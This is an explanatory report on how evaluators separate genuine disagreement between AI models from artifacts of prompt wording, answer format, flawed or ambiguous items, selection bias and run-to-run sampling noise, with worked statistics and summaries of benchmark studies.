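# How to tell real disagreement between AI systems from artifacts of prompting and resolution

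## What counts as a real disagreement between two AI systems?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same question. Researchers who evaluate these models look for such questions because two models that give different forecasts or diagnoses may represent the world differently. But models also give different answers for reasons that have little to do with how they represent the world. To tell the two cases apart, researchers use methods that psychologists, survey researchers and content analysts developed for human respondents, along with newer experiments on the models themselves.

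In this report, an item is one question, task or scenario that an evaluator puts to the models. A split item is one that the models answer differently. A run is a single answer from a model, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

In an invented example, an evaluator asks two models how likely it is that a country's unemployment rate will exceed 5% next quarter. Model A answers 80% and model B answers 30%. The national statistics office publishes two unemployment rates, and the evaluator does not specify which one to forecast. The unadjusted rate is the plain survey result, while the seasonally adjusted rate removes regular yearly patterns, such as winter layoffs on farms and building sites. The adjusted rate is now 4.7%. Next quarter falls in winter, when the unadjusted rate is usually about half a percentage point higher than the adjusted one.

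It is tempting to conclude that A is the pessimist about this economy. But at least eight things could have produced the 50-point gap, alone or together:

- Chance. A model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so another run of A might have ended at 60%.
- Wording. B might have given a higher figure if the evaluator had asked how likely the rate was to "stay at or below" 5% and then subtracted the answer from 100.
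- Answer format. Perhaps A had to choose between 20%, 50% and 80%, while B could write any number.
- A surface cue. Questions of the form "will this figure exceed that threshold" may mostly have had the answer no in B's training data, and B may answer low on the form alone.
- A different reading. A took "unemployment rate" to mean the unadjusted series and B the adjusted one.
- An unclear rule. Both models registered that there are two series, and they made different bets on which one the evaluator would use to settle the question.
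- Different information. A had a search tool and found last week's redundancy notices, while B's data ended a year earlier.
- Different beliefs. From the same data, A expects higher interest rates to reach employers within months and B expects that to take a year.

Elicitation is everything evaluators do to get an answer from a model: writing the prompt, choosing the format, settings and tools, and extracting the answer from the text. An elicitation artifact is a gap between two systems' answers that comes from the elicitation and disappears when the elicitation changes. An item's resolution criteria are the written rule and named source that determine the right answer. A resolution artifact is a gap that comes from an unclear or unevenly applied rule.

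Two models substantively disagree if their forecasts still differ when they interpret the same question the same way and use the same evidence, under any reasonable wording. To test for this, the evaluator varies the things that shouldn't affect a forecast, such as chance, wording, format and surface cues, and checks how much of the gap remains. The evaluator also has to make sure both models have the same interpretation of the question, resolution rule and evidence, because differences in these should change a forecast. For example, any sensible forecaster who learns that the question resolves on the unadjusted series will revise their forecast.

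Suppose the evaluator names the adjusted series, gives both models the same ten years of data, and averages over five paraphrases with twenty runs of each. If A now averages 38% and B 33%, then 45 of the original 50 points came from something other than beliefs about the labour market. If they average 75% and 35%, most of the gap remains, and it starts to look like a real disagreement. Even an evaluator who only cares about wording needs the repeated runs, because with one run per paraphrase, random variation gets mixed up with the effect of the paraphrase. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to a known error in experimental psychology, treating a random sample as if it were a fixed condition.

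Artifacts can hide disagreements as well as create them. If A and B both answer 60%, but A's answer refers to the unadjusted series and B's to the adjusted one, their answers match even though the models may disagree considerably about the economy.

The borders of the definition are partly a matter of purpose. "Any reasonable wording" needs a judge: a version of the question that adds "amid a wave of layoffs" is hardly a paraphrase, since it supplies evidence. And somebody who studies what ordinary users experience may care a great deal about wording effects, because a user who phrases the question badly gets the bad answer all the same. *State of What Art?* (2024), a study of how paraphrased instructions change test results, recommends different measures for different people on just these grounds. A developer interested in robustness should look at a model's average over many prompts, while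 someone building a product should compare models at their best prompts. Likewise, a firm that is choosing between A and B with their search tools attached is buying the difference in information too. Wording and search tools are nuisances only to someone who wants to compare world models, meaning the sets of connected beliefs that models' answers express across many items. (That is a claim about behaviour. It leaves open what goes on inside the model.)

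### Agreement beyond chance

A single item on which two models differ is weak evidence of real disagreement, so evaluators usually compare answers across many items. The most obvious measure is the share of items on which the models give the same answer, but it can be badly misleading. In another invented case, A and B each answer yes or no to 100 questions about whether some economic threshold will be crossed. Most of the thresholds are unlikely to be crossed, and both models mostly answer no.

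| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| A: no | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The models agree on 84 questions out of 100. But two models that scattered their ten yeses at random would also agree most of the time. Both would answer yes on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions and no on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two raters, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

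κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So although A and B gave the same answer to 84% of the questions, they barely agree on which ones to answer yes to. If each had answered yes to half of the questions and they had still disagreed on 16, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

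Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, missing answers and numerical scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that the overall mix of answers would produce by chance. The same problem as in the invented table occurs in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified texts from 14 political science studies themselves, 100 texts per study, without discussing hard cases. On whether a text concerned commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts concerned such issues. On fiscal policy, they agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73.

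For tests with an answer key, chance needs a different definition. The letters A to D carry no fixed meaning from one question to the next, so how often a model picks "C" is beside the point, whereas two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore take accuracy as the starting point. If two models have accuracies a and b and each question has k options, then models that err independently and spread their errors evenly agree on a share of questions equal to

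ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

The correction then works as it does in kappa. None of these coefficients can be used to tell why raters differ, because a low value could result from any of the causes in the unemployment example.

### Equal scores, different answers

Models often give different answers even when their overall scores are similar. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers item by item on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16 to 66% of items on MMLU-Pro and 17 to 65% on GPQA. Among the top models (accuracy above 60%), the ranges were 16 to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17 to 32% on GPQA. Yang and Wang call this "deep epistemic divergence".

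The observed rates of disagreement look low when compared with chance. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. Two models that each get 70% right and err independently would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 50% of the questions and disagree on the rest. The highest rate of disagreement in the top group is 38%. For two models at 40% accuracy, the same calculation gives 80% disagreement, well above 66%, the highest rate that Yang and Wang found between models of comparable accuracy. But some questions are easy for every model, so two models can agree more often than this baseline without reaching their answers in the same way.

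Still, other studies also suggest that models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. Among 71 models on another, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors. On forecasts, which are closer to the unemployment example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd. Some of that correlation arises because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, but the difference from human forecasters is large. Given these figures, a 50-point gap between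 two leading models would be surprising, which is a reason to check the question first.

Yang and Wang did not measure how much each model's answers differ from run to run. For the two tests, they used stored predictions from MMLU-Pro's creators and from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, and they report no repeated runs. They argue that the variation they found "is not random noise" because the prompts were fixed and the decoding was deterministic.

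Two models can give different answers under deterministic decoding without really disagreeing. Deterministic decoding sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the model always outputs its most probable next word. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Goel and colleagues give an example in which one model puts probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 on two options and another puts 0.51 and 0.49. At temperature zero, the two models would in principle give opposite answers every time, even though their beliefs barely differ. In practice, temperature zero doesn't guarantee that a model will repeat its answer. Messing cites an experiment in which accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage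 points, because of the computing infrastructure.

The stored MMLU-Pro answers also contain some randomness. According to the paper that introduced the test, *MMLU-Pro* (2024), software searched each response for a final answer and picked an option at random if it found none. Two Gemini models also received no worked examples in their prompts, while the other models received five. Yang and Wang do not mention how they dealt with the random picks or the difference in prompts. The random picks probably matter little for strong models. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors attributed 5% to the model not selecting an answer, which works out to between 1 and 2% of all items. The share could be larger for weak models.

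Anand (2026) notes in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Such designs may be common, but fewer than one in four of the 628 papers Anand audited stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

Yang and Wang's rates show that a researcher who swaps one model for another with the same score, asking each question once as usual, should expect many individual answers to change. That supports their practical warning. But the rates are not an estimate of substantive disagreement, or even an upper limit on it, because two models that both tend to choose the first option when unsure will sometimes agree only because of that habit. The rates are also specific to the models tested at the time. On 1 September 2026, the three best models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a subset of GPQA, scored around 95%, and two models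 at 95% can differ on at most 10% of items.

The second half of *Benchmark Illusion* argues that when scientists use models to label data, which records the models get wrong matters more than how many. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records with a true treatment effect of 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with about 94% accuracy gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, because one missed side effects mainly among treated patients and the other mainly among untreated ones.

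They then reran two published studies with eight language models in place of the human coders. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders, the programme's effect on argumentative writing was 0.44 when humans graded the work and 0.19 to 0.35 when the models did. The model whose scores tracked the human scores most closely did not give the estimate closest to the human one. In a study of Russian state television, human coders had found that broadcasts linked Russian officials to good economic news more than to bad. Labels from two of the models reversed that finding. Pairs of annotators differed on 29 to 66% of the news fragments.

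Random error is a poor explanation for the reversal because, as the simulation illustrates, it pulls an estimate towards zero. Moving an estimate well past zero takes errors biased in one direction. So Yang and Wang are probably right that the models applied "systematically different interpretations" to the task. The evidence doesn't support their further claim of distinct "world models", because two models can interpret an instruction differently without holding different beliefs about Russia.

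Nakamura and colleagues give some reason to think that unclear definitions may explain the splits. The 13 models they tested disagreed most on the texts that also divided the human coders. When they rewrote one study's instructions to include explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also moved closer to the humans. A sharper definition of what it means to attribute news to an official might shrink the Russian splits in the same way, but Yang and Wang don't report testing this.

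## How are items that split models found, and why are so many of them flawed?

Two leading models give the same answer to most questions, so an evaluator who wants to study how they differ has to search for items that split them. Evaluators usually run the models on a large pool of items and keep those that pass some test of disagreement or difficulty. This saves a lot of human labour, but the selected items tend to include a higher share of flawed questions, and of gaps due to luck, than the pool they came from. A question with two defensible answers is more likely to split two models than a clear one, and a large gap between the models is more likely when one of them had an unlucky run.

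### Maximum discrepancy competition

The most direct search picks the items on which two models differ most. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, developed it for image classifiers under the name maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition. Predictions cost almost nothing and human labels are expensive, so they spent the labels only where the classifiers were furthest apart:

1. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr, covering 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection.
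2. They ran 11 classifiers on every photograph.
3. For each pair of classifiers, they measured the distance between the two predictions in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Two breeds of dog are close together in the tree, while a chihuahua and a watermelon are far apart.
4. They kept the 30 photographs with the largest distance for each pair, provided both classifiers were at least 80% confident.
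5. Five graduate students answered two yes-or-no questions about each photograph: does it contain what the first classifier named, and does it contain what the second one named?

With 55 pairs, that makes 1,650 photographs to label, and the number would have been the same for a pool of a billion. The confidence threshold excludes near-ties. The method can also separate models that ordinary tests can't. Two of the classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet (73.36% and 73.31%), but one placed two spots higher in the MAD ranking.

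Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the selected photographs, and neither was right on 13.6%. On the other 32.9%, both were right because the photograph showed more than one thing, such as guacamole and a mortar, and each classifier named a different one. So about a third of the most extreme splits in a pool of 168,000 came from a question with more than one correct answer, even though the students had already replaced any photograph that most of them found hard to label.

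Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, adapted the method to eight language models. They picked the instructions to which two models gave the least similar responses, and penalized instructions that resembled ones already chosen, because the set might otherwise fill up with one type of failure. People then chose the better response or declared a tie. A tie could mean that the responses were both good or both bad, in different ways. For open-ended instructions, dissimilarity is a rather weak sign of disagreement, because two good short stories on the same theme may have almost nothing in common.

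The method is still in use. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied it to ten reward models, which score chatbots' responses so that developers can train on the scores. For each pair of reward models, they compared the models' margins on two responses to the same prompt (the score for the first response minus the score for the second) and looked for the prompts where the margins differed most. They kept ten cases per pair, 450 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which response was better. The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its cases and the worst on 24.9%. The ranking differed a lot from the one on an established benchmark.

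Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate some reward models. They may be right, but two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. A case can rank high even when both reward models prefer the same response, since margins of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 0.8. The judge also had to name a winner even when the responses were equally good, so some of the reshuffling could reflect the judge's preferences.

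### Filtering and writing items to defeat a model

Adversarial methods select items that a chosen model, the adversary, gets wrong. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, does this by filtering an existing dataset. It uses the adversary's internal representation to turn each item into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and checks how often they get the items they weren't trained on right. It then drops the items that they get right too often and repeats the process until a round removes very few. It was meant to remove items that a model could answer from surface cues alone.

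The other approach is to have people write new items against a live model. In Adversarial NLI (2020), the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Writers saw the model's answer immediately and had an incentive to fool it. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third, retrained each time on the examples from earlier rounds. Dataset builders still work this way. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, describe 607 mathematics problems written between November 2025 and January 2026 by experts, who rejected or revised any problem that didn't defeat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking.

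These searches look for items that a model gets wrong, not for items that split models. But an item that one model gets wrong will often separate it from the others, and the evaluator's choice of adversary then determines which model looks worse. To measure this effect, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, and then tested all 18 on the remaining items.

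The filtered sets were harder for every model. On MNLI, for example, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next, partly because all the scores were now close together and not far above chance. Models also did disproportionately badly on the sets they had helped to filter, typically dropping several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Similarly, in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had worked against, scored well below it. If the writers had worked against a different model, that model would probably have come last instead.

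### Generated value conflicts

Evaluators can also generate items that are likely to split models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (October 2025). They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. They also generated versions of each request in which the user leans towards one of the values. This gave them over 300,000 varied scenarios, which they put to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

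To measure disagreement, they had Claude 4 Opus write a scale of possible responses for each scenario, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and place each model's response on the scale. Every response received one score for each of the two values. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations across models:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

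Zhang and colleagues counted a scenario as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5. This requires at least two models to be three or more points apart, the distance from neutral to either extreme. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

An even split reaches the threshold more easily than a lone dissenter does. If six models score 1 and six score 4, D is exactly 1.5. If 11 models agree and one differs, that one has to be six points away, at the opposite end of the scale. Zhang and colleagues looked for lone dissenters separately. The formula also uses only one response per model, scored by one AI rater, so a high D may partly reflect variation between runs or rater error.

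What they mainly wanted to find was problems in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They gave the OpenAI specification to three AI judges and asked whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. A response failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. They did this for 1,000 scenarios from each of three sets:

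| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the bottom row most. If five models respond quite differently and all break the rules, perhaps the rules leave no acceptable response. Their example is a request for information that has legitimate research uses but could also be risky. Refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions", and answering breaks the safety rules.

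The increase from 1.1 to 5.1% is good evidence that disagreement is a sign of problems in the specification. It's weaker evidence about any particular scenario, because a scenario can also be too difficult for all five models, and at least one model complied in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios. The 17.9% in the top row may be more useful for comparing the models' characters. For instance, when a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some offered other safety advice and others offered nothing, a difference that came from the models because the specification allowed both.

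The judges also often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average. Judges flagged about 40% of responses on average, so chance alone would produce 52% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, is 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the omission sacrificed accuracy.

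### Why flawed items pile up among the splits

In an invented pool of 1,000 questions, 40 are flawed, for example because they have two defensible answers. Two models split on half of the flawed questions and on 5% of the 960 sound ones. That gives 20 flawed splits and 48 sound ones, so 20 of the 68 splits (29%) are flawed, compared with 4% of the pool. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(flawed | split) = P(split | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(split) = 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.068 = 0.29

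Now suppose that the models improve, and split on only 1% of the sound questions. The sound splits fall from 48 to about 10, the 20 flawed ones stay, and the flawed share rises to about 68%. Nobody has changed the questions. The better two models get at sound questions, the more of their remaining splits will come from flawed ones. (The 4% is made up, and the real rate varies between question sets, forecasting questions included.)

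Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect, which he calls error enrichment, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Two groups of researchers have relabelled these images, so the wrong labels are mostly known. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one family got wrong. About 21% of the mislabelled images were therefore in this group, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter test halved the number of images left, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

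His results on CIFAR-10, another image collection, look like the second half of the invented example. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, but the best classifiers hardly ever misclassify a correctly labelled image. The strictest tests left between 13 and 36 images, and about half were mislabelled.

Every classifier failed on Guo's images, though, and a wrong answer key doesn't by itself make models differ from each other. If two models both give the right answer and the key is wrong, both are marked wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a search for this pattern in MMStar, a test for models that take images and text. On 134 of the test's 1,500 questions, every readable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the key. A search for splits would miss all of these, along with ambiguous questions that push every model toward the same answer.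 Such questions may not be rare, because when two of the three models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, against about 27% by chance.

The flaws that split models are more likely to be in the question than in the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes items with "no stable single best answer", including questions with duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, and pairs of responses that are about equally good. The photographs with two objects in the MAD competition are another example. Phang and colleagues found something similar in two of their text datasets, where five people had labelled every item. Those people agreed less on the items that survived the filter when the adversary was stronger. They couldn't tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but a comparison of models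 on such items depends heavily on the labels people were least sure about.

Flawed items can be overrepresented in a set without making up most of it. In a text-classification study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second labeller disagreed with the official label on 37 of 1,065 items. The classifier was wrong on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the rest, but there were so few contested items that they accounted for only 11% of its errors.

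Human checking can also undo the enrichment. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, from which annotators picked the clear ones with a single object. A person who relabelled a sample for Guo, without seeing any model's output, found 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied roughly the same selection rule to ImageNet images without the human check, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. AdVQA collects image questions that had fooled models, and its builders removed those that annotators judged invalid. It had fewer disputed answers than the ordinary set Guo compared it with (10.5% against 19.2%). The checking probably explains both results, although these sets also differ from their comparison sets in other ways.

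### Why selected gaps shrink

Even if every question is sound, a search for large gaps between models will find gaps that are partly due to chance. Suppose two models, each run once, give forecasts on an item that differ by 40 percentage points. Some of that gap would reappear on fresh runs, and the rest is noise. Noise widens some gaps and narrows others, but a search for the largest gaps mostly selects items where noise widened them. When the models are run again on those items, the gaps shrink on average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

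If the true gaps are centred on zero, and both they and the noise are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap on a fresh test is the observed gap multiplied by a shrinkage factor:

shrinkage factor = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, the factor is 0.5, and an observed gap of 40 points should be about 20 on the second test. Averaging four runs of each model in the original search would cut the noise variance to a quarter, which would raise the factor to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and the expected gap on the second test to 32. These figures are averages over many items, so some individual gaps will hold up completely and others will vanish or reverse.

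This kind of error can last a long time in a widely used dataset. In 2019, researchers built ImageNet-v2 as a fresh copy of the ImageNet test, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. To make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, the researchers had shown each image to about ten people, recorded the share who said it matched its label, and chosen new images whose shares matched those of the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that ten people give only a noisy estimate of that share. Most of the candidate images were of lower quality than ImageNet's, so a candidate's high share was often due to chance.

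They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every fair coin ten times and keep those that come up heads each time, the selected coins look identical to the rigged ones, and only new flips can tell them apart. Engstrom and colleagues did the equivalent and showed each image to 40 new people. The new images had scored slightly higher than the old ones in the original readings (73% against 71%), but they scored lower in the fresh readings (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for the biased selection, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

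A more recent case is closer to a comparison of two models. SkillsBench tests whether written instructions, or "skills", help AI agents with coding tasks. It runs each agent on each task with and without them. Skills help on average, but agents did worse with them on some tasks, and other researchers had started to use these losses to decide which skills to drop. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, asked whether the losses were real, since each condition had at most three runs. They set aside one run with the skill and one without, used the remaining runs to select the combinations of agent and task that showed a loss, and then measured the loss in the runs they had set aside. The average loss was 56.2 points in the runs used for selection and 9.9 points in the runs set aside.

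The remaining loss is unlikely to be chance alone (the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 16.8 points). But Zhang and Long warn against reading 9.9 out of 56.2 as the fraction of the harm that is real. The selected cases mix different effects, and a temporary fault that hit several runs on the same side would look just like harm from the skill. Results for single tasks were even less stable. On one task, the same skill files appeared to add 38 points in the first batch of runs and subtract 28 in the second.

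### Checking a selected set

The simplest remedy for regression to the mean is to run each split item again and estimate the difference from the new runs alone. Including the runs that were used to find the split would bring back part of the bias. An evaluator can also estimate how many splits luck alone would produce by pooling the two models' runs on each item, reassigning them to the models at random, and counting the splits. Zhang and Long did this with their two conditions. If skills had no effect, about 328 of the 1,421 combinations would have shown a loss. The real data had 169, so the number of losses was no evidence of harm. They also tested rules for leaving out skills that seemed unhelpful. One rule appeared to gain about 3 points when they scored it on the same runs it had used to decide, but it gained 4.5 points on shuffled data, where there was no real effect.

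Fresh runs matter more when items are selected for the largest gaps, such as the 30 widest between two models, because the top scores in any list sorted by a noisy score are inflated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show this for leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. When they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the winner's first score was off by 2.38 points on average. A statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

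Rerunning the models doesn't fix flawed questions, because an ambiguous question stays ambiguous, so someone has to inspect the items. Difficult items can remain after this inspection. Guo took 5,735 images that most of his classifiers had missed and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled object according to both relabellings. Other classifiers got 22% of the full selection and 44% of the verified images right, so the verified images were still difficult.

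Another safeguard is to choose the items with one group of models and compare a different group on them. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to judge how difficult a set is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, checked whether selection by one group carries over to other models. They started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with one model left out and tested that model on the resulting set. Mid-ranking models scored within 3 points of the average of the models used for selection. The paper reports that the ranking always matched the original, but its table shows two models less than a point apart changing places. A model that had never been in the group scored 59.0%, close to the group's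 average of 57.9%.

That is a much better result than Phang and colleagues got, probably because the selection was so mild. It kept almost two thirds of the questions, whereas a search for extreme splits may keep one in a thousand. A little of the same unfairness remains. The model gemma-4-31B scored 59.0% on the final set, which its own mistakes had helped to select, and 61.3% on the set chosen without it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the published figures imply a difference of about 6 points. The test also compared only average scores, so we can't tell from it whether a split between two particular models on a particular question would carry over.

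Evaluators also need a random sample from the same pool, ideally mixed in with the selected items so that checkers don't know which is which. Without the 1,000 random scenarios, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues could not have said whether 5.1% was high. The random sample is also the right one for measuring how often the models agree, because if an evaluator keeps only the items on which A and B differ, their observed agreement is always zero. In the earlier table of 100 yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.11. On the 16 splits alone, with eight in each direction, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. Any two models would get −1 on a balanced set of their own splits, so it carries no information about them. An evaluator who has checked all 16 splits but only 21 of the 84 agreements can still recover the right figure by counting each of those 21 four times.

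The judges' kappa of 0.42 doesn't have this defect, because Zhang and colleagues chose scenarios by differences among the responding models rather than among the judges. It may still not apply to other responses. The judges flagged too many of the 5,000 for them to be a random sample of the scenarios, and easier cases could produce a different kappa.

Finally, the amount of disagreement that an item can produce depends on its difficulty. If every model fails a problem, there is nothing to disagree about, at least when the evaluator records only right and wrong. Cabrera and colleagues gave five models five attempts at each of their 607 problems and took the variance of the failure rates across models as the measure of disagreement. A failure rate x lies between 0 and 1, so x² is never larger than x, and it follows that

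variance ≤ μ(1 − μ)

where μ is the average failure rate on the problem. The limit is 0.25 when μ is 0.5 and only 0.09 when μ is 0.9. A search for high variance will therefore favour problems of medium difficulty, and a topic on which models seem to agree may just be very hard or very easy for them.

Cabrera and colleagues correct for this by dividing the variance by its limit, which leaves out the 90 problems that every model always solved or always failed. Chance still affects the corrected score. Five identical models, each with a 50% chance of failing on every attempt, would average about a sixth of the maximum score, because five attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

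## Would each model give the same answer if asked again?

Two runs of the same model can give different answers to the same item, just as two different models can. Before evaluators attribute a disagreement to a difference between models A and B, they need to know how often each model's answers differ between runs.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

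exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer service agent with four possible next steps, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% |

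The scores are the same in every row. At temperature zero, 100 runs would give 100 order lookups, whether the second option was far behind or almost tied. Fixing the random seed also hides the model's uncertainty, because every run repeats the same draw.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, examines why a model's answers still vary at temperature zero. The company's researchers sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The responses varied because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a token's score. That order depends on how many requests the server processes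 in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that differences this small can change the chosen token only if the top two scores are very close. Variation at temperature zero therefore suggests that the model was close to a tie at some token. It's a poor measure of how close the scores were, since the 992 to 8 split depends on server traffic as well as on the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that at higher temperatures, the numerical differences hardly matter for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

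Answers from agents with tools can also vary because the tools return different results. A search may return a different page an hour later, even with a fixed seed. To isolate the model's own variation, an evaluator can record the search results once and replay them on every run.

### Subtracting each model's disagreement with itself

Suppose that A answers yes to an item with probability p on each run, and B with probability q. One run of each will differ if A's answer is yes and B's is no, or the other way round:

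P(A and B differ) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of A differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it leaves the excess disagreement:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

| p | q | A and B differ | Average disagreement of a model with itself | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
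| 0.6 | 0.4 | 52% | 48% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 42% | 33% | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.81 |

In the first row, the models differ about half the time, but so do two runs of either model. In the last row, nearly all of the disagreement would remain if the models were run again. The first row has a higher raw disagreement rate than the second but a lower excess.

The correction works only at a temperature where the answers can vary. If the models in the first row gave one-word answers at temperature zero, A would always answer yes and B always no, and the excess would be 1. Taking each model's majority answer over many runs would also give an excess of 1.

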